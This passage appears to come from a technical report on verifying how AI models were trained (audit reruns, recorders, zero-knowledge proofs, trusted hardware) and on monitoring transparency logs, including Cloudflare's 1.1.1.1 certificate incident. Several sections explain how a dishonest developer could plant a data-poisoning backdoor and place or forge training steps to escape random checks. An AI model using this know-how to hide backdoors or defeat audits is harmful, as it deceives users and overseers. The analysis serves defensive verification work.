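4. The members of a committee each rerun those stretches and vote on whether to accept the work.

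The committee compares gradients, which show how strongly and in which direction a batch pushes each weight. It looks at the whole range of differences instead of the average, so a large discrepancy in a few weights still stands out. To decide how much difference to tolerate, Su and colleagues first measured the differences that occur in honest training on ten kinds of GPU. None of the attacks they tried succeeded on a stretch of training that the committee reran.

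Checking 5% of a million-step run would add an estimated 14.3% to the computation. The provider would have to store about 46 GiB, compared with 91 TiB if it saved the training state at every step. These estimates are for training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

The method doesn't suit private datasets, because the committee needs to see the data. It also leaves 95% of the stretches unchecked. To discourage cheating, the provider pays a deposit, about $490 in this example, and loses it if the committee rejects the work. That may deter a provider from cutting corners, but not one that stands to gain far more from a backdoor. In Su and colleagues' formula, if cheating is worth V to the provider, the audit catches it with probability p, and honest work fails with probability η, the deposit must exceed roughly

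(1 − p)V / (p − η)

If we ignore the provider's fee and any saving on training costs, a backdoor worth $1 million would require a deposit of about $21 million when p = 5% and η = 0.5%.

### How much can a random check miss?

If a verifier checks each step with probability 1%, a false step goes undetected 99% of the time, and k false steps all go undetected with probability 0.99ᵏ. The table also gives figures for higher checking rates.

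| False steps | Chance that all escape, checking 1% of steps | Checking 5% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 250 | 8% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 300 | 5% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

A developer who trained on an entirely different dataset would have to falsify thousands of training steps and would almost certainly be caught. A small amount of poisoned data is much harder to catch. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor. If a dishonest developer added one to each of 250 steps, checking a random 1% of all steps would catch at least one of them 92% of the time.

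But the developer could put the documents closer together. The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, and large training runs often use batches of more than a million tokens. All the poison could therefore fit into a single step, and it would escape detection 99% of the time. Poison might work less well when it arrives all at once, but even if it were spread over 25 steps, it would escape detection 78% of the time.

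A verifier who reruns more steps is more likely to catch a single false one, but a 95% chance of catching it requires rerunning 95% of the steps, which nearly doubles the computing.

Checking long stretches instead of separate steps can also help the attacker. Suppose 250 consecutive false steps all fall within one of OVIG's 2,000-step stretches. A committee that checked 5% of the stretches would miss them 95% of the time. If it instead checked 1% of the steps independently, it would miss them only 8% of the time.

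Nguyen and colleagues tested the arithmetic on networks with up to 500,000 parameters. Their simulated cheat skipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the training and invented the missing records. The verifier reran ten stretches of 50 steps each. If a share s of the training is fake, the chance of passing should be at most (1 − s)¹⁰, or 35%, 3% and 0.1% for the three shares tested. Depending on the type of network, 31–49% of the fakes passed when 10% of the training was skipped, and 2–4% passed when 30% was skipped. None passed when half was skipped. Most of the excess over the predicted 35% was due to chance in which stretches were drawn. But one fake passed because the first 35 steps of a stretch were genuine, so the result fell within the tolerance for rounding differences.

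They calculate that rerunning 29 stretches of training would catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training was fake. Their ten draws would find a change to a single stretch, such as a planted backdoor, only 1.5–12% of the time. The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model for an extra statistical test. That test added almost nothing to what the reruns detected.

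### A recorder inside the training program

In *Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma do the checking on the developer's own machines. A separate program, which we can call the recorder, does the following at every training step:

1. It makes compact summaries, called sketches, of the weights and optimizer state, and hashes the batch.
2. After the training program has computed the update, it sketches the new weights and state.
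3. It derives a random number from the record so far and a secret of its own. This number triggers a check on 1% of steps.
4. If there is a check, it reruns the declared update from the earlier state and compares the results.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the new one and moves on to a new signing key.

The developer can't know whether a step will be checked until after recording its result. The sketches after each step must also match those before the next one, so the developer can't make an undeclared update between two recorded steps.

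To sketch a weight matrix W, the recorder multiplies it by a fixed random matrix Q with fewer columns. A change Δ leaves the sketch unchanged only if ΔQ = 0. If Q has l columns, such a change almost always alters at least l + 1 weights in every row it affects. A small local edit therefore shows up in the sketch, and an edit that doesn't must alter more weights, so a check is more likely to find it.

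Anyone who later downloads the model can multiply its weights by the same Q and look for the result in the record. This connects the record to the released checkpoint, which a logged dataset alone can't do.

The recorder also stores a hash of every fixed-length run of tokens, so readers can search the training data for a particular text. But someone who knew the beginning of a document could use the hashes to guess the rest, and the developer couldn't limit the number of guesses because the hashes are in the record.

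The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% on a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or replaced in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. However, the tests spread the false data evenly over the training, and an attacker who concentrated it in a few steps would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

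The biggest weakness is that the recorder runs on a machine the developer controls. A developer who extracted the recorder's secret could sign an invented history. To prevent this, the recorder hides the secret in deliberately obscure code, and *Training Witnesses* makes the "engineering assumption" that the developer can't copy, change or imitate that code. The recorder also has to share a Python interpreter with the developer's program, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference there "best-effort".

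A stronger version would use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that it ran a given program correctly. The formal security proof assumes a link this strong, but the speed measurements come from the version with obscure code. Nobody has yet shown that the system can have both the proven security and the measured speed.

The proof can also give a weaker guarantee than 0.99ᵏ. Suppose the developer edits the weights directly, leaves the optimizer state alone and chooses a change that the sketch can't detect. A check can then catch the edit only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the edit affects a tenth of the weights, the chance of catching it falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and 300 such edits would all escape detection 74% of the time. In Liu and Sharma's tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the sketch detected every edit, including those optimised to avoid it.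 Training on a false batch normally changes the optimizer state too, and a check compares all of that state, so the 1% figure applies.

The record also begins with whatever weights the developer supplies. A developer training from scratch could generate these weights from a published random number. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from an earlier model, and the record can't show what data that model trained on.

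### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step, so a false step can't go undetected by chance. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for models made of decision trees. The developer proves that it knows a dataset D and a model M that match the public commitments, and that M = Train(D), without revealing D or M.

The developer expresses the training as equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of the points, where |F| is the number of values each variable can take. Because |F| is very large, a false equation almost never passes. For operations that are hard to write as such equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

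After proving where the model came from, the developer can also answer other questions about the data. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, which lets an auditor request any calculation on the committed data and weights. For example, the auditor could ask what share of the records came from a particular website and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that *zkDL* (2023), an early system for neural networks, took under a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a later system, took about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Kaizen also combines the proofs of many steps.

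In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest so far. These were steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the time at about 250 seconds per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that developers can fold the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. This saves work for the verifier, but the developer still has to prove every step.

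Liang and colleagues also report results for a model with 13 billion parameters, for which proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But their method proves only how well a finished checkpoint scores on texts an auditor chooses, not how it was trained. An unusually good score on one article would suggest, but not prove, that the model had trained on it.

These proofs also use exact arithmetic, while GPUs round their results, so the proofs describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch unacceptable for training and propose a design that checks the GPU's actual arithmetic. Before training, the developer would publish the Merkle roots of the dataset and starting weights, along with a hash of the model's design. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results. An auditor would then pick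 some steps for the developer to prove.

A developer could still invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. The design therefore includes devices that record traffic between machines in the data centre, and the hashes have to match this traffic.

They cite an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Their own design would add an estimated 2–10% to the developer's costs for a model with 405 billion parameters, because the developer would prove only the selected steps. A false step outside that selection could therefore go undetected, as in the table above. They list 13 unsolved problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, though many leading models depend on both.

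### Training inside protected hardware

Trusted hardware can also cover every step, with much less overhead. In Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues run the training program inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. Their software hashes each stage's inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the result. Each signed record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from a finished model back to its data. The records go into a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

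If a developer trained the model further outside the protected area, the model's hash would no longer match the one in the signed record. The record would also include the hash of any data the developer added inside the protected area.

The Atlas researchers tested their system on two fine-tuning projects. One used BERT, an older language model, and the other used BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance and comes in versions based on models with about 2 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, training took less than 8% longer with Atlas. The researchers argue that the design would resist the attacks they consider, but they don't report trying any. They also cite other researchers who fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 in similar environments with less than 10% overhead.

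Atlas relies on verifiers, who check the records on behalf of users, to be honest. It also relies on the transparency service, which Spoczynski and colleagues assume works correctly. This service keeps the log and the list of correct hashes against which verifiers compare models and software, so a dishonest operator could add a tampered model's hash to the list.

The threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the machines. Someone who extracted the hardware's signing key could forge the record of an entire run without the risk of being caught that random checks create for each false step.

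Atlas's attestations come from the main processor and don't yet cover the GPUs, which do most of the computation when large models are trained. Atlas protects data as it moves between the two, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer GPUs with their own protected areas to close this gap.

### Why the order of log entries matters

All these methods depend on the developer committing to something before it knows what the verifier will check. A log can provide evidence of the order. For a training run, the entries would need to go in as follows:

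1. Before training, the developer logs the dataset's root, the starting weights, the training program and its settings.
2. During training, it logs commitments to its saved states.
3. After training, it logs the final checkpoint.
4. Only then does a public source of random numbers pick the steps to rerun, and only then does the auditor choose the test data.

A developer that logs the dataset after training can choose one that makes the model look good. If it learns early which stretches of training the verifier will rerun, it can also cheat on the others. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem in their own design, which reveals the selected stretches as training proceeds. Once all ten selected stretches have appeared, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest. They suggest deciding independently whether to check each stretch, with the same probability every time, so that earlier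 selections don't reveal whether later stretches will be checked.

The first entry also keeps a developer from repeating a falsified run until one passes. A random check of 1% of steps misses all 300 false steps in a run about once in 20 attempts. *Training Witnesses* therefore counts an abandoned run as a failure. If the rules require an entry before every run, the developer can't later hide the failed attempts.

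Test data has the same problem. Suppose an auditor publishes a test on Monday, and the developer logs a model on Tuesday and passes on Wednesday. The log shows that the model hasn't changed since Tuesday, but the developer could have built it specifically to pass.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues designed training data so that a model honestly trained on it would pass a known test and fail elsewhere. One model scored over 99% on the auditor's data but under 30% on new examples of the same kind. A perfect proof of training wouldn't have revealed the trick, because the model was trained on the committed data.

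In July 2026, they reported that six of nine published schemes for certifying models were at least partly exposed to such attacks. Three of the six were exposed only if the auditor used public test data, which is common practice. They propose that the developer commit to the model before the auditor independently draws fresh data. The auditor can't safely reuse that data for the developer's next model, because the developer may have learned it during the first audit.

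## Who would watch the log, and why?

A publisher has a good reason to look for entries that someone else makes in its name, but nobody has as good a reason to look for the publisher's own misconduct. Witnesses don't fill this gap, because they check only that existing entries haven't been changed or removed, not what the entries mean. Even watching for one's own name is easy to neglect, as Cloudflare found in 2025.

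### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. All of them went into public logs. Cloudflare did not notice them, even though it runs such logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates.

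Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the full history. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong IP addresses. It revoked five within about half an hour and four more after three to six weeks. The other three were still valid at the start of September 2025, including one from May.

Outsiders then noticed the certificates, and someone posted about them on Hacker News on 1 September. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for security researchers, and its staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described the three valid certificates on a public Mozilla mailing list. Cloudflare's team saw a mailing-list report that morning and declared an incident 69 minutes later. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the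 next day. By then other people were searching the logs for Fina's mistakes, and they soon found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address, and several for private addresses.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. An attacker would have needed a private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted it by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

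Cloudflare blamed three failures of its own. Its monitoring system sent no alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even if it had sent them, Cloudflare had not set up enough filtering, and its staff could not review so many certificates by hand. It also had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy. It promised to fix all three failures and to change how it sorts outside reports.

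The discovery also depended on luck. Most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out and they would still have worked.

### Too many alarms

Cloudflare's customers also received too many unneeded alerts. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the company watches the logs for more than 650,000 customer domains. It used to send an alert whenever it renewed a customer's certificate, which could happen six times a year. One customer turned the alerts off for every site, explaining, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." The alerts would have become more frequent, because the maximum lifetime of a certificate will fall to 47 days by 2029.

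Cloudflare now filters its own certificates out of the alerts it sends customers. When it generates a key pair for a customer, it stores a hash of the public key before the certificate is logged. If a newly logged certificate contains a key whose hash is stored, Cloudflare sends no alert. About nine years earlier, Mozilla's security staff had considered a similar system, in which employees would register their plans to request a certificate and software would check new log entries against the register. Even with this filter, Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* tells customers that most alerts are routine, and the feature is off by default.

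Log operators can cause false alarms too. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) announced the closure of a log whose certificates had all expired. Chrome still listed the log as active when it went offline. Andrew Ayer warned that monitors would raise alarms and that needless alarms reduce the value of real ones. Valsorda put the log back online.

The same discussion suggests that some checks had lapsed without anyone noticing. The log had stopped signing new tree heads several days before it went offline, and nobody complained. Ayer guessed that no remaining monitor checked for this. Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, was still working through the 2025 logs and planned to give up on part of them because he lacked the resources.

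### How much do monitors miss?

Few domain owners can read the logs themselves. In 2018, keeping up with even the smallest adequate set of logs meant downloading about 28 GB a day, according to *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019). So most owners rely on a third-party monitor.

Li and colleagues queried five monitors for every valid certificate of 1,000 popular websites and pooled the results. No monitor had found all the certificates in the pool. Sun, Lin and colleagues then queried six monitors about some 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020 (*Certificate Transparency Revisited*, 2024).

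| Monitor | Missing, 2018 | Missing on at least one day, 2020 | Never returned, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The two studies used different websites, so the table doesn't show whether a monitor improved. The percentages also make the risk to a typical site look larger than it was, because a few very large domains account for many of the missing certificates. Entrust returned at most 5,000 certificates per search. That limit explains three-quarters of the certificates it missed but affected only 22 domains. Most of the certificates SSLMate missed were due to server errors during searches for two domains.

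Delays and software bugs matter more to an ordinary site. Some monitors took two days to show nearly all new certificates, while Entrust took 34 days. Entrust's search was also case-sensitive. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as "www.facebook.com", and a search for the lowercase address would not have found it.

Five years later, *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that all five monitors it tested ignored capitalisation, but SSLMate's monitor still failed to return some certificates with unusual characters in a name field.

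Sun and colleagues point out that Certificate Transparency has checks on the CAs and the logs but none on the monitors. Their program, which compares results from several monitors, found 14 likely flaws. Other researchers want monitors to provide proof of their work. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) describes an extension that would let subscribers verify the notifications they receive. Treitz and Künnemann describe a version with receipts, which would let a domain owner show that a hired monitor had failed to react to a rogue certificate.

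### When is it worth watching?

A party that cares only about its own interests will watch a log if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a bad entry in a given year, d is the chance that the party catches it in time, L is the loss it would then avoid, and c is the yearly cost of watching. The cost includes the time that staff spend reading alerts.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a publisher faces a 1% chance each year that a thief logs a malicious model in its name. Watching the log would catch the entry 80% of the time, and each catch would save the publisher $5 million. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × $5 million = $40,000 a year. If watching costs $10,000 a year, the publisher should do it.

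Suppose the publisher itself logs a false claim about a model, again with a probability of 1%, and that the claim would cost a million users $50 each. Catching it would save $50 million in total, so watching is worth $400,000 a year to the users as a group. But it is worth only 40 cents to each user, so none of them will spend $10,000 on it.

Larger victims may not watch either. Suppose ten companies use the model and each would lose $2 million. Watching is worth $16,000 to each company, so any of them would pay the $10,000 cost if it expected nobody else to. But once one company watches and publishes what it finds, a second independent watcher raises the chance of detection only from 80% to 96%. That increase is worth $3,200 to the second company, less than the cost of watching. Each company would rather let another one pay, and if they all wait, nobody watches. They could split the cost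 at $1,000 each, but someone would have to organise it.

Effective monitoring can also look like a waste of money. Attackers who know that someone is watching may not attack, and the monitor's owner then keeps paying for a service that finds nothing.

Cloudflare had good reason to watch the logs because its reputation was at stake, and it already had a copy of them. But it had no working alert for IP addresses, so it had almost no chance of catching the certificates, and it didn't know this until outsiders told it.

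### Publishers watching for their own names

Publishers who log models through Sigstore can use a free program called rekor-monitor. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* explains how to run it on one's own computer or as a scheduled job on GitHub, a site where developers store code. In the example setup, the program does the following every hour:

1. It compares the log's latest signed tree head with the one it saved last time and checks a consistency proof.
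2. It searches the new entries for identities the publisher has listed, such as an email address or the name of an automated build process. It can also search for particular signing keys.
3. If it finds any, it opens a GitHub issue or sends an email.

The program can search Fulcio's certificate log as well as Rekor.

The monitoring program was not ready for everyday use until recently. *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, a 2025 funding request, asked OpenSSF for $96,000 to pay for 320 hours of work. It stated that the program's maintainers had no time to develop it further, and that Sigstore knew of nobody who was monitoring Fulcio's log and comparing its entries with Rekor's. By December, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), the firm had added support for the new version of Rekor and made the GitHub job ready for anyone to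 use.

Setting up a scheduled job still takes some effort, so OpenSSF is also paying for a website where people could sign up for alerts. Sigstore (2026) reported in the first quarter that an early version was available. A separate service would also have a security advantage. If a publisher uses the same GitHub account to sign models and run the monitor, a thief who takes over the account could turn the monitor off.

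There is little public evidence about who uses these tools. Trail of Bits mainly has software package maintainers in mind, who far outnumber the people signing models. Red Hat includes the monitor in its own signing product, and NVIDIA's AICR project switched to the new Rekor partly for this kind of monitoring. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* describes a public copy of Rekor that researchers can query without running a monitor, but OpenSSF advises software producers to keep monitoring the log itself.

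An alert shows only that someone signed something under the publisher's identity. A publisher that signs often will get many routine alerts, like Cloudflare's customers, and could use a similar filter. Its release software could add each manifest's hash to a list just before signing the manifest, and the monitor could report only entries whose hashes are not on the list. The publisher would have to keep the list where someone who stole its login could not edit it.

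### Who would catch a dishonest publisher?

Each certificate names a domain, which gives a monitor something to check. An entry for a model may contain only a hash and the signer's identity, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the training data was what the publisher claimed.

A watcher with a fuller entry could notice that a version has two different hashes, that a released model has no entry, or that the publisher logged a dataset only after training had finished. But any of these might have an innocent explanation. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) similarly notes that outsiders can prove that a log operator deleted an entry, but that a suspicious certificate does not conclusively prove that anyone misbehaved.

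It also matters who can act on a discovery. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based systems, notes that only browser makers can respond to a bad CA by blocking it. In the 1.1.1.1 case, about nine hours after Cloudflare reported the certificates, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking them.

Hubs are the closest equivalent for downloadable models. They already have the files, so they could hash each upload, compare it with the log and remove any model that doesn't match. This would take little work, but it wouldn't catch false claims about how a publisher trained a model. A hub also needs popular publishers to stay, so it may be reluctant to remove their models, and it can't police its own misconduct. Hubs couldn't check closed models, because publishers don't upload them.

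Rights holders lose money if a developer uses their work without permission, so they would have a reason to check each new dataset. But they are unlikely to find their work if the developer won't answer questions about a private dataset, or if the developer's copy differs slightly from theirs. They also have no particular reason to look for a backdoor or a false safety claim.

A rival lab would have the necessary expertise and might gain customers from a competitor's scandal. The best precedent is Google's exposure of Symantec, but Google was a victim in that case, and its browser gave it a power over Symantec that labs don't have over each other. Labs might also leave each other's entries alone so that nobody examines their own. A rival could exaggerate, so its findings would be credible only if others could check them.

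An insurer that covered harm from AI models would have more to lose than any single user, because it would pay for many users' losses. It could watch the log itself or charge lower premiums to publishers who allowed inspections. However, it would care only about harms its policies cover, up to their limits. This argument is theoretical, with no track record in certificates to support it.

Regulators are supposed to act on losses spread across the public, and they may have legal powers to demand the weights and training records that a hash conceals. They would still need enough staff to decide which entries to investigate. Paid auditors could do this work, but an auditor paid by the publisher has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. Audits can also miss a great deal, as the audits of Symantec's partners did.

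AI systems could greatly reduce the work of reading a log. Zhang and colleagues used a tool based on GPT-4 to extract 95 rules from the technical standards for certificates, including 50 that earlier studies had not covered. After the researchers reviewed the rules by hand, an ordinary program applied them to 34.8 million certificates containing international text. About 249,000 of them, or 0.7%, broke a rule.

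That worked because the standards specify what a correct certificate looks like. An AI monitor could similarly compare a log entry with the publisher's documentation and safety reports, and it could download and test a model whose weights are public. But it couldn't learn more from a bare hash than a person could. Someone would also have to investigate its alarms, and thousands of doubtful ones could recreate Cloudflare's problem.

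### Paying people to look

A bounty gives a watcher a reason to care about other people's losses. If a watcher has nothing of its own at stake, the reward B must satisfy

p × d × B > c

With the invented figures above, the reward B would have to exceed $1.25 million, because a watcher would expect to work for more than a century, on average, before catching one bad entry. If several watchers competed and only the first to report got paid, the reward would have to be even larger.

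Planting false entries would allow much smaller rewards. Suppose an independent tester adds ten fake entries a year, in the names of publishers who have agreed to it, and pays $1,500 for each one that a monitor reports. A monitor that catches 80% of them earns $12,000, enough to cover a cost of $10,000, and is also watching when a false entry appears that the tester didn't plant. The tester also learns what share of the planted entries each monitor misses.

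In a small test of this kind, Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and checked which monitors found them. Four of the five monitors found every certificate within eight hours, but Facebook's was still missing 21 about four weeks later. A tester could do the same for models by logging entries under a publisher's name. Planting a convincing false claim about training data is harder, so this method would mainly improve the search for entries that use a stolen identity.

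Rewards are useful only if someone reads the reports. Two people sent correct reports through Cloudflare's official channel, but the company acted only after a public post. A publisher or hub could therefore be required to answer reports by a deadline, with a public record of those still unanswered. A requirement to monitor the log would be harder to enforce, because a publisher could run the software and ignore its alerts, but planted entries would expose that too.

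Grants suit the software because one program can serve everyone and no single user has enough reason to pay for it. The $96,000 for rekor-monitor is far less than it would cost for every publisher to build its own. Investigating a publisher's claims costs more, and the expense recurs because each new model needs fresh work by people with access to private evidence. Developers could pay for these investigations through a common fund, as the ten companies in the example could have done, if someone else chose the auditors and decided which models they examined.

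## How can a log be stopped from showing different people different histories?

The most promising protection is to have independent witnesses countersign every tree head and users' software reject any tree head with too few countersignatures. Merkle tree proofs can't prevent a split view on their own, because each proof connects an entry or an old root to one particular tree head, and an operator can sign conflicting tree heads for different users.

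### Two trees, both with valid proofs

Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 records version 2 of a model. An attacker who has taken over the publisher's account signs a doctored checkpoint as version 2 and wants one company to install it. The publisher could see the doctored checkpoint if it were added to the public log. So the attacker colludes with the log operator, or steals the log's signing key, and builds a second tree whose entry 5 records the doctored checkpoint instead.

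This changes leaf 5, node 4–5, node 4–7 and the root. Everything else in the tree stays the same.

| | What everyone else gets | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 5 | The genuine checkpoint | The doctored checkpoint |
| Inclusion proof | Leaf 4, node 6–7, node 0–3 | Leaf 4, node 6–7, node 0–3 |
| Root computed from the proof | Root A | Root B |
| Signed tree head | Size 8, root A | Size 8, root B |

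The two inclusion proofs are identical. The victim hashes the doctored entry, works up the tree and gets root B, which matches the signed tree head that came with the entry.

Consistency proofs also pass. Suppose the victim saved a tree head when the log had four entries. Both trees begin with those four, so the operator only has to send node 4–7, giving the victim a different version from everyone else's. Each person combines their version with node 0–3 and gets the root they expected.

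The operator can never merge the two trees again. When the log reaches 16 entries, the consistency proof from size 8 is a single hash, node 8–15. Someone who saved root A hashes it together with that node and gets the new public root. The victim does the same with root B and gets a different value. The operator therefore has to maintain a private tree for the victim indefinitely or stop answering the victim's requests. But software that checks one download and saves no tree head never runs this test.

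### Gossip between users

Anyone who obtains both tree heads can prove that something is wrong, because the two heads have the same size but different roots, and both have valid signatures from the same log. Gossip is any way of bringing such tree heads together.

In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) proposed using ordinary web traffic to pass tree heads between a website's visitors. A browser sends its latest tree head along with a request to the website, and the site replies with the latest one it has. If the two are the same size, comparing their roots is enough. Otherwise, each side asks the log for a consistency proof and then keeps only the larger tree head, which would expose any split view that the smaller one could.

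An operator that keeps two conflicting trees can't produce a valid consistency proof between them. It could send an invalid proof or not reply, but an honest log that is offline doesn't reply either. Chuat and colleagues therefore have other participants repeat the request before anyone concludes that the log is at fault.

They also designed a version in which browsers and sites exchange two tree heads and the proof that connects them. They simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of internet users taking part. Exchanging only tree heads caused extra requests to the log equal to 8.58% of the participants' secure connections. Including the proofs reduced the figure to 0.0058%. In both versions, at least 70% of participants had a tree head from the past day.

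An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can defeat this scheme by blocking the sites that take part or impersonating them with rogue certificates. The attacker can't simply delete the tree heads from the messages, because the connections are encrypted. Chuat and colleagues expected that even a country-wide attack would probably be discovered when somebody took a laptop abroad and visited an honest site. Desktop computers and servers in data centres may never be taken abroad.

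Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, moved the work from browsers to the network. In their design, logs send tree heads unencrypted. Routers copy any that pass through and forward the copies to a separate computer, called a challenger. The challenger contacts the log through an anonymising service such as Tor and requests proof that the copied tree heads are consistent with the one it receives. Because the service hides who is making the request, the log's operator can't tell which tree to show.

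Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes from about 3,500 networks for 20 days to estimate how many users their design would protect. If 32 of the largest networks took part, tree heads would pass through their routers on the way to 31.6% of users when the log was at Google, and 58.1% when it was at NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Google's figure is lower because its servers are close to users, so traffic passes through fewer networks. An attacker could exploit this by renting a server near the victim. An attacker who controls the whole path can avoid participating routers, and Dahlberg and colleagues accept that their design doesn't protect the victim in that case.

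Both designs also act too late, comparing the victim's tree head with others only after the victim has accepted it. If the file contained malicious code, that code could already have disabled the gossip software.

Neither design came into general use. Dahlberg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no gossip mechanism was widely deployed, and Treitz and Künnemann describe the exchange of tree heads as deprecated and never implemented.

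### Chrome's checks on receipts

On the web, a dishonest operator doesn't need a second tree, because browsers don't check that a certificate with a receipt was added to the log. Treitz and Künnemann report that Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't make this check, and give no information for Edge and Brave.

The two receipts that browsers require don't solve the problem if an attacker can choose which logs issue them. Treitz and Künnemann count seven or eight trusted log operators, depending on the browser. Any two dishonest operators would be enough for an attack, so users need all but one to be honest.

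Chrome's receipt auditing is meant to catch such logs. Google checks the log for a random sample of the certificates that opted-in users encounter. If a certificate is still missing after the deadline for adding it, the receipt is signed evidence against the operator. This check also exposes a split view if the operator shows Google the clean tree.

As with random checks of training steps, a large attack is much easier to catch than a small one. If, for illustration, Chrome audited 1% of these users' certificates, it would detect an attack on 300 of them about 95% of the time, but an attack on a single user, such as a journalist being spied on, only 1% of the time. It would almost certainly detect an attack on the scale of DigiNotar's.

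Receipt auditing also depends on one company, Google. Participants have to tell it some of the sites they visit, and no other monitor receives these reports.

### Who can be blamed?

Treitz and Künnemann's machine-checked analysis, published in September 2026, also covers gossip. They asked whether each gossip method could be used to identify everyone responsible for a rogue certificate without blaming anyone innocent. They assumed that certificate authorities and logs could cheat, separately or together. The table shows their results when the monitor is honest but the log may not be.

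| System | Can it identify a CA that issued a rogue certificate? | Can it identify a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | No | No |
| With gossip | No | Yes |
| With receipt auditing | Yes, if the certificate is audited | Yes, if the certificate is audited |

Receipt auditing removes plain Certificate Transparency's reliance on an honest log. Gossip doesn't, as a false-alarm attack shows:

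1. The log gives a user a valid inclusion proof for a perfectly good certificate.
2. The user sends the tree head, but not the certificate, to a monitor.
3. The log shows the monitor a different tree that doesn't contain the certificate.
4. The monitor finds that the two trees are inconsistent and correctly blames the log.

The monitor still can't tell whether a CA did anything wrong. The log's operator might have been hiding a rogue certificate, or might have shown different histories to cast suspicion on an honest CA. The tree head contains only a root hash, so the monitor has nothing signed by the CA. In receipt auditing, the user sends the certificate itself, which the CA signed and can't disown.

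The result for receipt auditing depends on the generous assumption that the monitor knows which certificates each domain owner requested. A company that watches for its own name knows this, but Google doesn't know it for every site on the web. Google can find out on its own that a certificate is missing from a log, but it would often need the owner's help to decide whether the certificate was rogue.

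Treitz and Künnemann also assume that Merkle tree proofs work perfectly, and their models don't include witnesses.

### Witnesses sign before users accept

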